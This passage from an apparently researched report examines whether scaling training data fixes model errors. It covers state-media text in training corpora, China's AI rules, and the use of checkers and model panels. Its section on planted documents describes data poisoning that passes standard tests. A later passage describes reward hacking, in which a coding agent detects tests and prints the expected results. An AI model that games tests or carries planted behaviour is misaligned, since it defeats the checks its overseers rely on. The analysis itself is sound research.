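"Model collapse" often refers instead to the decline that can follow when each generation of models learns from the previous one's output. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, explain it with models that only estimate an average. The first model estimates the average from n real measurements, then generates n artificial ones around its estimate for the next model, which does the same. Each generation adds its own random error, so the variance of the estimate after T generations is T/n. After 50 generations, the estimate is as poor as if the first model had used a fiftieth of the data.

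Growing the data can prevent this build-up of random error. If every generation doubles the number of artificial measurements, the variance never exceeds 2/n. Xu and colleagues prove for a broader class of models that the amount of data must grow faster than in proportion to the number of generations, and faster still if the estimation method has a systematic bias.

An easier remedy is for developers to keep the old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that the collapse no longer occurs if each generation adds synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it. *Position* (2025), a critique of the alarm about model collapse, points out that the most worrying results assume full replacement, which leaves no real data after one round. In practice, developers don't discard human-written web data each time they train a model.

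These replies are compatible with Dohmatob and colleagues' findings, because the two sides mean different things by collapse. Keeping the old data stops errors from growing without limit over the generations, but errors may still stop falling as a developer adds more data, because a constant share of misleading text can keep them above a certain level. Synthetic data do harm only to the extent that they differ from the truth, though. If a stronger model's answers are mostly correct, c² is small and training on them does little harm, which fits the success of Chinese laboratories with distillation.

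### What filters catch

This arithmetic applies to developers who train on text as they find it, but in practice developers clean it first. Removing duplicates helps more than it may seem to, because it stops an article that appears on 500 websites from being counted 500 times. Developers can also give trusted sources more weight, although Dohmatob and colleagues show that in their setting, the best weight for the misleading part of the data approaches zero as the data grow. To weight the data this way, developers have to know which part is misleading.

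Whether a language model learns a claim can also depend on the style of the text, not only on how often the claim appears. Krestnikov cites earlier work in which models trained on conflicting texts tended to follow the more formal one. A model may therefore learn a true claim from a few scholarly articles even if many careless posts contradict it, or a false claim from an official communiqué.

Filters are best at removing the errors that scale could have overcome anyway. Garbled pages, spam and scrambled tables are easy to recognise without knowing anything about their subject. A fluent falsehood that many respectable sources repeat in different words isn't a duplicate and doesn't look like poor text, so someone has to know it is false to remove it. Krestnikov similarly argues that coordinated errors would get past filters that look for a lack of diversity. State media can produce such errors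 deliberately, but they also arise when analysts rely on the same few reports.

A country that scales carelessly may therefore lose only a little accuracy on subjects where errors are scattered or where experts write most of the text. Programming and arithmetic are even safer, because later training can reward answers that a computer has checked. The loss is greatest on questions about a rival's intentions and secret forces, where sources copy each other and the people who know the answers stay silent. More text of the same kind would make a model's answers to those questions more consistent, but users could not easily tell whether the answers were also more accurate.

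## Does state-controlled or planted text distort models in practice?

State media are a likely source of systematic error, because a government can have hundreds of outlets repeat one claim in nearly the same words. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) presents evidence that such text reaches both American and Chinese language models and changes their answers.

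Most research on this subject measures how favourable a model's answers are to a government, not how accurate they are. An answer that praises a Chinese port, for example, may be accurate. But if a model's answers about a government are more favourable in one language than in another, at least one of them must be slanted.

### How state media get into a model's answers

Waight and colleagues compared five-word sequences in the Chinese documents of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, with those in articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese total, which is roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched.

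The higher figure matters more for political questions, because a model learns how to describe Xi Jinping far more from documents about him than from the recipes and product reviews in the same collection. Even if state text makes up only a quarter of the documents about him, its message can be the most common one if the rest disagree with each other.

Companies rarely publish their training text, so the researchers looked for traces of state media in commercial models. They gave the models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media and asked for the rest. The models completed the phrases correctly 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they did for phrases from ordinary web pages. This is good evidence that the phrases were in the training text, though some may have come from pages that quoted state media to criticise them.

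Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further pretraining Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta with 13 billion weights. After training on as few as 6,400 state-coordinated articles, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. If the articles had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with writing systems similar to that of Chinese.

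This experiment is the best evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers changed the training text themselves. However, they trained Llama 2 on the articles in one concentrated batch after its ordinary training, whereas a commercial model would encounter them scattered among trillions of other words. The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, however slightly.

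The researchers then tested commercial models by asking the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing which language each had come from, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. The pattern also held for questions that real users had asked chatbots, and for questions about Russia and North Korea.

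Finally, Waight and colleagues looked at 37 countries that each have one dominant language. Models asked in that language gave answers more favourable to the government where the media were less free. Where the press was freest, the answers differed little from those in English. The researchers say this is only a correlation, because countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much text their citizens put online. That is why they studied China in more detail.

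The original tests date from 2023 and 2024, so one of the researchers, Solomon Messing, repeated several of them on current models. Across 38 countries, less press freedom went with more pro-government answers (a very strong correlation of −0.89). Every current model still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro was overwhelmingly favourable to China in both languages, and the most favourable of the nine models in each. Messing tested only finished models, so the evidence about cause still depends mainly on Llama 2, which is more than three years old.

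Two of the results bear directly on hardened error. Waight and colleagues report that the gap between Chinese and English answers grows with model size. Messing found that newer, larger models complete state-media phrases at much higher rates than older ones and tend to be even more positive about China in Chinese.

This is some of the best evidence so far against careless scaling, but it isn't conclusive. A model that can finish a party slogan may also have learned that the phrase is a slogan. Newer models differ from older ones in data and later training as well as size, and larger models write better Chinese, which may include imitating official style better.

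### American models asked in Chinese

*State Media Influences LLM Responses*, an article on Waight and colleagues' work, lists models built by Anthropic and OpenAI among those affected. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at Tsinghua University in Beijing, measured the effect in more models in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*. A common flaw in such tests is that a model can look biased when it simply agrees with whatever it reads. The team removed this flaw by putting each claim to the models in two opposite forms. One form stated that an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the other stated the reverse. A model's scores cancel to zero if it accepts both statements, but not if it consistently accepts one and rejects the other.

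The team asked five Chinese models, five American ones and one European one about seven such topics in English and Mandarin, and collected 19,712 answers. They scored each answer from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-US). All 11 models gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English, by 0.84 points on average. In Portuguese, which the team used as a check, the average shift was only 0.12 points, so most of the effect is specific to Mandarin.

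The developer's nationality mattered about as much as the language. Chinese models averaged −0.75 across both languages, and American models averaged +0.12. Guey and colleagues found that the two effects roughly add together, so they can be combined to estimate each group's score in each language.

| Estimated average position | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| American models | +0.5 | −0.3 |
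| Chinese models | −0.3 | −1.2 |

By this estimate, an American model's answers in Mandarin take about the same position as a Chinese model's answers in English. An American official who avoids Chinese models for fear of propaganda but questions an American one in Mandarin may be exposed to more of it than they expect.

The gap between the two groups also varied by subject. It was widest on Taiwan, at 1.50 points, and almost disappeared on the role of the dollar, where both groups leaned towards the Chinese position. Guey and colleagues call the language effect an association because they observed the models' behaviour without changing their training. They tested only one model from most developers, and several of the American ones were small, cheap versions. Many of the questions are matters of opinion, so a pro-China answer to them isn't a factual mistake.

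Questions about who governs Taiwan are more factual, though still contested. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten such questions in English and in the traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, passed an answer only if it acknowledged the island's sovereignty and avoided a list of Beijing's stock phrases. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed every question in both languages. Claude Opus 4.5 passed all ten in English and eight in Chinese, and DeepSeek R1 failed all ten in both.

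Ko reports that 15 of the 17 models showed language bias, but in the paper's own results only 12 differed between languages. The other five, including DeepSeek R1, had the same result in both languages on every question. With only ten questions, most of the differences could be due to chance. Ko finds a statistically significant difference for only one model, DeepSeek Chat, which passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. That result relies on an approximation that works badly for such small numbers. An exact calculation gives a 12.5% probability that chance alone would produce a gap that large, well above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

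Ko suspects that DeepSeek deliberately tuned its English answers to promote Beijing's views abroad. A simpler explanation, part of which Ko also raises, is that traditional characters lead the model to draw more on text from Taiwan and Hong Kong. The benchmark is more useful as evidence that the problem is avoidable. GPT-5.2 must have been trained on plenty of Chinese web text, yet it passed every question in both languages. This is consistent with Messing's findings, because a model can avoid Beijing's phrases about Taiwan and still describe China's leaders more warmly in Chinese than in English.

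The researchers in Beijing and the legislator in Taipei both found that several American models lean further towards Beijing's positions when used in Chinese. Because they work in very different political environments, their agreement makes it less likely that either result merely reflects the views of whoever produced it.

### What China's rules require

Chinese developers face a second source of distortion, because the law governs both what their models learn and how they answer. Since August 2023, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, in English via AGORA) have required public AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and banned content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. The measures also require developers to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. These requirements conflict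 whenever an accurate statement makes China look bad.

A national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 sets numerical requirements for applying these principles. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the standard, describes what developers must do at each stage.

| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Reject a source if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy" |
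| Filtering | Screen all training data with keywords, classification models, manual checks or similar methods |
| Using foreign text | Combine it "reasonably" with domestic text |
| Testing answers | Show that at least 90% of sampled answers avoid all 31 listed risks |
| Testing refusals | Keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer |

Many of the 31 risks, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, would worry regulators anywhere. Others are political, including separatism and damage to the national image. CSET notes that a draft of a related standard on training data treated censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety. The final version took effect on the same day in November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standard* (2025).

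The rule on refusals may distort answers more than the filters do. A model can't pass by declining every question about China, because the 500 questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. The easiest way to pass is to train the model to answer such questions fluently and in the approved way. Users can't tell from such an answer that something has been left out, as they could from a refusal.

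CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because competition is fierce and companies release new models quickly. The 2023 regulation also covers only services offered to the public, so companies and research institutions may develop and use models internally without following it. In principle, a Chinese ministry could have an uncensored model for its own analysts, although they might still hesitate to pass on what it produced.

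### Does censorship hold Chinese AI back?

Some American commentators conclude that censorship will cripple Chinese AI in general. Joe Buccino, a retired US Army colonel, argues in C4ISRNET that the Great Firewall, China's system of internet controls, speeds up model collapse by depriving models of independent reporting while AI-generated text fills the Chinese web. He imagines a Chinese trade official who uses a domestic model to estimate the effect of Western sanctions and gets a misleading answer because the training data lacked an honest account of earlier sanctions.

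HotAir's *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms* (2025) makes the related argument that the poor quality and availability of Chinese data will be a key limit on the country's AI. Much of the early Chinese web has disappeared. The blogger He Jiayan found that searches for well-known figures such as Jack Ma returned few or no pages from before 2010, though a huge number must have been published then. Censorship is one reason, and another is that companies closed old platforms that made no money.

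The text that remains is scarce and hard to reach. The Next Web's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026) reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with 49% for English, and that the apps WeChat and Douyin don't share their data with outside developers. But their owners, Tencent and ByteDance, build their own models, so the shortage is worse for independent laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot than for the country as a whole.

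Censored or missing Chinese text doesn't seem to be a general handicap for Chinese models. They are only about half a year behind American models overall, and Kimi K3 came first in tests of front-end coding. Programs and mathematical proofs are the same inside and outside China, so censorship probably does little to weaken a model's coding or math.

Chinese developers also have plenty of foreign text. The national standard allows them to use it, which contradicts Buccino's claim that Chinese training data contain no criticism of the government. Even a source that passes the sampling test may contain up to 5% forbidden material before filtering. In fearing model collapse, Buccino also assumes that developers discard their older human-written text, which they don't need to do.

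Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) found indirect evidence of how much Chinese models have learned from abroad. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, they gave two surveys of moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models, then compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. The surveys covered topics such as loyalty, fairness, divorce and euthanasia. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, reduced the resemblance to Americans only slightly.

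The most likely explanations are that Chinese models train on a lot of English text or on the outputs of American models. Either would weaken the claim that censorship has isolated them. But the researchers left out the survey's questions on political regimes, where censorship should matter most, because there were no Chinese responses to compare with. A model can easily give typical American answers about divorce while following Beijing's position on Taiwan, since the rules require only the latter.

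Some analysts think China's data is an advantage. In *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Staheli (2026) told a congressional commission that Chinese AI companies can draw on datasets collected by the state, and that Beijing can press companies, universities and defence organisations to pool their data. American companies hold more or better data in some areas but treat it as a competitive secret. Staheli also expects China's factories and warehouses to generate records that are hard to copy. When a robot drops a part or a delivery arrives late, a sensor records it, and developers can train the next model on that record.

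Propaganda is largely not a problem for data of this kind, because they record physical events, such as whether a part fell. They may help China build better robots and systems for recognising faces and tracking vehicles. However, Staheli presents much of the industrial advantage as a possibility, and Beijing evidently doesn't think it has enough good data yet. In June its National Data Administration announced a plan to build checked training datasets for industries such as energy, healthcare and farming by 2028.

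China's data advantage and handicap therefore affect different kinds of work. China may have better data than the United States about factory operations and worse data about what its own citizens think. Neither is strong evidence of which country will have the better model overall.

### Planted documents

A foreign government that doesn't control a country's media can still plant text where developers will collect it. This tactic, called data poisoning, needs far less text than state media produce. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of planted documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models grew.

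The finding suggests that an attacker needs to plant about the same number of documents to affect a model trained on ten times as much text, while the developer has ten times as much text to inspect. Scaling alone is therefore no defence against planted documents, although it dilutes random errors. A country that scales quickly without checking its sources gives attackers a better chance.

The result concerns a narrow behaviour in models much smaller than today's best. It doesn't show that a few documents could change a frontier model's output about the Chinese navy, because the training data includes thousands of competing pages on that subject. But Staheli warns that poisoning is hard to detect, because a poisoned model may perform normally on standard tests.

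Staheli is more concerned that many American developers start from overlapping copies of the open web, often from one large crawler, which Staheli calls a "data monoculture". Censorship, coordinated fake activity or poisoning that affected those copies could reach many supposedly independent American models at once. Staheli thinks China's leading laboratories have more control over how they produce and collect their data, which may make them harder for outsiders to poison. That control also makes them easier for the Chinese government to influence.

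Evidence that foreign networks already influence chatbots is mixed. The best-known case is Pravda, a group of websites that republish Russian propaganda in dozens of languages and have few human readers. In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten leading chatbots on false stories the network had spread and found that they repeated the stories about a third of the time. Later that year, a more sceptical study by Alyukov and colleagues in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found that only 5% of answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning that the claims were disputed.

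Alyukov and colleagues think chatbots use such sites mainly when reliable pages on a subject are scarce, and that successful manipulation of the models is a less likely cause. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between the two results. A question about an obscure false story will often lead to the few sites that published it, while most ordinary questions won't. Both tests are more than a year old, and neither can easily separate what a model learned in training from what it found by searching the web. The distinction matters because a developer can block a website from search results in minutes but can't quickly remove what a model learned from it.

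### Which uses suffer most

Distorted text does the most harm where wrong answers are not discovered quickly. How quickly they are discovered depends more on the task than on which country built the model.

| Use of the model | What would expose a distorted answer | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| Writing software | Running the program | Small |
| Managing a factory | Sensor records and finished products | Small |
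| Predicting what Beijing will say | The next official statement | Small |
| Judging public support for a government | Free polls or elections, if there are any | Large |
| Estimating how a rival would act in a crisis | The crisis itself | Very large |

Predicting official statements is an unusual case because state media are the right data for it. A model that has learned the party line well can accurately forecast how the foreign ministry will respond to a visit by an American politician. But it may be poor at judging whether the public agrees with the ministry or whether officials privately expect its policy to fail. An analyst who sees the model succeed at the first task may trust it too much on the second.

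An American analyst in Washington could be in a similar position to Buccino's trade official. Suppose the analyst wants to know how people in a Chinese province would react to a blockade of Taiwan, and asks an American model in Mandarin to draw on local sources. Much of the local text comes from state media or from people who know that censors may read it, so the answer may overstate support for Beijing. If a second American model trained on much the same web pages agrees, that adds little evidence, because the two models probably share the error.

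Asking again in English is a quick check. If the answers differ, the language is affecting them, but the analyst still doesn't know which is closer to the truth. If they agree, the model may be slanted in both languages, as DeepSeek V4 Pro is. For questions like this one, the analyst needs evidence from outside the models, such as interviews with people who have left the province or records of how its residents behaved in earlier crises.

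## Can later training and checking correct what the data got wrong?

Even if more text of the same kind can't remove an error that many sources share, a developer can still try to correct it afterwards, either by training the model further or by having something else check its answers. A pessimistic calculation about scaling alone shows how important these corrections are.

### How slowly scale alone removes error

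In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) argue that scaling can't make language models reliable enough for science. They start from an early scaling law in which a model's error falls in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the resources a developer puts in and a larger α means error falls faster as N grows. Cutting the error tenfold takes 10^(1/α) times the resources. OpenAI's experiments in 2020 gave exponents between 0.05 and 0.095, which Coveney and Succi generously round up to 0.1.

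| Exponent | Where it comes from | Resources needed to cut error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Random sampling in scientific simulations | 100 times as much |
| 0.1 | Coveney and Succi's figure for language models | 10 billion times |
| 0.05 | OpenAI's 2020 figure for compute | 100 billion billion times |

The training compute of the largest models has grown more than ten-billion-fold since 2010. But developers began with very small models, and another increase of that size would cost more than any country could pay.

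The calculation treats loss as a measure of mistakes, which Coveney and Succi concede is not entirely correct, and its formula omits the floor that appears in the Chinchilla scaling law. With the Chinchilla exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, cutting the removable part of the loss tenfold takes about 870 times the weights and 3,700 times the text, or roughly 3 million times the compute. That is still out of reach, so they are still right on their main point, that nobody will get rid of a model's errors just by making it bigger.

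Coveney and Succi limited their argument to models that learn by predicting text. They did not analyse reasoning models, which developers train further to work through a problem at length before answering. They doubted that agents built on language models would escape the problem, but saw more promise in systems where a model proposes ideas freely and other software evaluates them. Much of the progress since then has come from such systems.

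### Training on answers that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers works as follows.

1. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as equations with known solutions or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model attempts each problem many times. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. The checking program gives each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
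4. An algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts that beat the average for that problem more likely, and the others less likely.
5. The developer repeats the cycle with new problems.

Suppose most web pages teach a faulty method for some calculation, so the model gets it right in only 2 of 16 attempts. The average mark is 0.125, so the algorithm scores each right attempt at +0.875 and each wrong one at −0.125. The faulty method is seven times as common, but this has no effect on its marks. After enough rounds, the model should use the correct method almost every time. A majority vote among the same 16 attempts would have chosen the wrong answer.

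The model does have to find the right answer occasionally, because it learns nothing from a problem it always gets wrong. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and a more than 99% chance in 5,000. A country with more chips can run more attempts and so train on harder problems. When there is a checker, compute can therefore make up for poor training text, even if most of it is wrong.

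The best evidence of how far this can go comes from mathematics in autumn 2026. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language and have a program such as Lean check that every step follows from the ones before it. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October with a version that Lean can check. The proof implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest known problems in computing. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

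On 2 December, Anthropic posted a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. A formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026). In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to find a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes OpenAI's credit for the method, but people can trust the proof whoever deserves the credit.

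The models can't have copied these proofs from their original training text, because mathematicians had not yet found them. The companies don't publish full details of how they train their models, so the proofs are stronger evidence for the value of a checker than for any one training method.

Checking still takes effort, and OpenAI did not do all of it before publishing. On the same day in October, it posted 722 mathematical manuscripts, about 45% of them with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project (2026). It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026). Proof checkers are very good at catching such errors.

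A checker also confirms only what it tests. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a person has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. A coding agent can earn full marks by writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected results. Training that rewards this teaches the model to pass tests without improving its programming.

Training on mathematics also doesn't teach a model which facts in its text are false. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The two models they classed as reasoning models averaged 70%, and the others averaged 75%. Two models are too few to show that reasoning hurts, and some of the others can also reason at length. But most of the questions required knowing a legal fact, and a model that never learned the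 fact can't work it out by thinking longer.

### Why models guess when they don't know

Without a checker, the next best thing is a model that answers "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, explains why models often fail to do this. Even error-free text would leave a model with gaps, because many facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, appear only once or not at all and can't be worked out from a pattern. Later training should then teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses birthdays will be right about once in 365 tries, so it scores higher than one that answers "I don't know". Developers who train their models to do well on such tests therefore reward guessing.

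Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The penalty is one point at a threshold of 50% and nine points at 90%. At the 90% threshold, answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 90% likely to be correct.

The AA-Omniscience test, from the company Artificial Analysis, uses the one-point penalty. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong, partial and missing answers. When the test appeared in November 2025, only three leading models scored above zero, according to *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Scores have since risen a great deal.

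| Model | Tested | Right answers per 100 | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16 | 26% | 22 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39 | 64% | 39 |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39 | 81% | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 65 | 64% | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67 | 73% | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Current version | 79 | about 57% | 12 |

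The last column is calculated from the others, except for Fable 5.2. Its wrong answers and hallucination rate are both calculated from its net score of 67 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. That version, from October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy, so the table, if anything, understates the latest progress.

Larger models know more. Artificial Analysis (2026) finds a strong relationship between size and the share of right answers among open-weight models. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4 led in right answers because of its size and pretraining compute. The best current model gives about a quarter as many wrong answers as GPT-5 did. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that scaling mainly makes models more firmly wrong, at least for the business, science, health, law and software questions that make up much of the Artificial Analysis test.

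However, greater knowledge doesn't make a model less likely to guess. Fable 5.1 answered slightly more questions correctly than Fable 5 but also guessed more often, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the two effects cancelled out. Some developers have reduced guessing directly. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In the current version of the test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is next at 8%. A country can therefore have models that rarely guess without having the largest ones, if its developers make this a goal.

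Which model is best for a government depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a defence ministry decides that one wrong answer does as much harm as nine right ones do good. Fable 5.2, which gets 79 of every 100 questions right and 12 wrong, would then score 79 − 9 × 12, or −29. A model that knew only half the answers and had a hallucination rate of 4% would get two of the other 50 wrong, and would score 50 − 9 × 2, or 32. By default, then, Fable 5.2 would be the worse adviser even though it knows more, but it might decline more questions if someone told it about the penalty.

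Rewarding models for admitting ignorance does little, though, to correct errors that are repeated throughout the training data. A model trained on 700 copies of the same false missile range will have high confidence in it, so it will pass a 90% confidence threshold and state the wrong figure. Tests that use short questions with known answers may also overstate how reliable models are at writing reports. In tests by Manrique and colleagues, the best model chose the right option in 90.5% of multiple-choice questions, but no model scored above about 0.45 out of 1 for the correctness of its written legal answers. Only about half of the laws and rulings the models cited were correct.

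### Do models catch each other's mistakes?

A ministry that can't check a model's answer could ask several models and trust the answer if they agree, provided they make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with exam-style questions from two public leaderboards. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on one leaderboard (349 models, 12,032 questions) and 60% of the time on the other (71 models, 14,042 questions). If the models had picked wrong options at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more on their mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

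Shared training text is one likely reason. Another is that some wrong options are more tempting than the rest. The official answers to exam questions of this kind also contain some mistakes, and when two excellent models both reject a wrong official answer, they appear to share an error. Such cases make up a larger share of the apparent shared errors as models make fewer real mistakes. The rise in agreement may therefore exaggerate how much the best models share false beliefs.

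Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to judge the others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. The same problem can affect training, since developers often have another model mark answers that no program can check. If the judge has learned the false missile range, the model in training is rewarded for repeating it, and the later training reinforces the error instead of correcting it.

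Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In November 2026, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

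Suppose two models check the same claims and each accepts 10% of the false ones. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 1% of false claims. With the correlation of 0.36 that Gorbett and colleagues found within one family of models, both would accept 4.2%. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.26, which reduces the share to 3.3%. Halving each model's error rate within the same family would reduce it to 2.0%. A ministry would therefore do better to choose two accurate models than two from different families.

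Across 15 open-weight models and five sets of claims, as much as 37% of what two models agreed on was false. Some of the models were very small, so this figure is a poor guide to how often the best current models would agree on a false claim. But it shows that agreement alone can be weak evidence that a claim is true.

The researchers also looked for ways to detect shared errors without knowing the right answers. One is to put a claim and its opposite to both models, much as Guey and colleagues did in their tests of political bias. If both models accept that port A is deeper than port B and also that port B is deeper than port A, they share an error. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are consistent and the method misses the error. A model with a hardened error will usually answer this way.

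Another method trains a detector on the models' internal signals. Given one false claim and one true claim that both models had accepted, the best detector ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time, where chance would be 50%. On kinds of claims that the detectors had not seen in training, the figure fell to 64–66%. An intelligence agency would probably have to use a detector on unfamiliar kinds of claims, because few past claims about a rival's secret plans have confirmed answers that it could use for training.

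Asking many more models has the same problem. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models gives only about as much information as two independent votes. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 in the formula for averaging correlated sources.

The Colombian law test shows the effect on a real task. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the multiple-choice questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. The vote did improve on the average model, which was right only 75% of the time, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is slightly too strong. But if 15 models of that accuracy had made independent errors, their vote would have been right about 98% of the time, so shared errors removed more than half of the possible gain.

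Manrique and colleagues also point out that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and infer that the group as a whole "knows" the answer. But each question had four options, so if 15 people guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

They see more promise in giving models authoritative sources to consult, such as the text of the law. But in earlier tests they cite, commercial legal tools that look up documents before answering were still wrong between 17% and 33% of the time. This approach is also harder to use for questions about a rival's plans, because the rival usually keeps the authoritative documents secret.

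### Which national security tasks have a checker?

The table sorts national security tasks from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Task | What can check an answer | How far later training can correct bad data |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Running the attack | Very far |
| Logistics | A program that tests the plan against loads, fuel and distances | Far, if the inputs are accurate |
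| Translation | A bilingual reader, or a text with a known translation | Fairly far, but less for slang and code words |
| Reading satellite images | Site visits, other sensors, or images of known objects | Fairly far, unless the rival uses decoys |
| Judging a rival's intentions | Later events, which are few and ambiguous | Only a little |
| Choosing aims | No outside fact | Not at all |

Even in software, where a successful attack proves that a flaw exists, failed attacks don't prove that a program is safe, however many there are. Training on successful attacks therefore helps an attacker, who needs only one flaw, more than a defender, who has to find them all.

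In logistics, a program can quickly reject a plan that puts 30 tonnes on a 20-tonne truck, but it can't detect that floods last month washed away a bridge still listed in the database. That error is in the inputs rather than in what the model learned, and a convoy or an exercise will expose it within days.

Translation and image analysis need people, at least to prepare the examples. An air force can photograph its own aircraft from above and train a model on images it can label with certainty, but it can't do this for a rival's newest aircraft or for inflatable decoys it has never seen. An intelligence service can have a linguist check a sample of translated messages. Having a second model translate them back is a weaker test, because both models may mistranslate the same phrase.

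Judgments about a rival's intentions are harder to correct because so few events show whether they were right. Developers can train a model on small forecasts that events soon settle, such as whether two leaders will meet by June. It takes roughly 180 such forecasts to tell fairly reliably whether a model is right 70% of the time or only 60%. There have been fewer than 180 nuclear crises, and skill at predicting summits may not carry over to them. Simulated crises can supply more cases, but their outcomes depend on their designers' assumptions. Real events can also be hard to interpret. If a rival never attacks, a government may not know whether it deterred an attack or the rival never planned one.

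No later event can prove a government's choice of aims correct in the way that a test proves a program correct. A model can show that two aims conflict or that the budget covers only one of them, but which to give up depends on what the country values. If developers instead train the model on officials' approval, it will learn to recommend aims those officials already favour.

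## Do faster and larger AI systems give leaders a clearer view of strategy?

Better AI can give leaders more accurate answers to factual questions about a crisis. Leaders also have to know what they want, which more computing power doesn't determine. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that AI makes prediction easier and so raises the value of its complements, good data and human judgement.

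Prediction here means filling in missing information, whether or not it concerns the future, so recognising a tank in a blurred photograph counts. Judgement means deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) compare the two to bread and butter in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, an earlier version of the argument. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and want more butter. Similarly, a headquarters that can get a hundred predictions in a morning needs reliable data for all of them and someone to decide which ones matter.

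### A blockade, divided into predictions and choices

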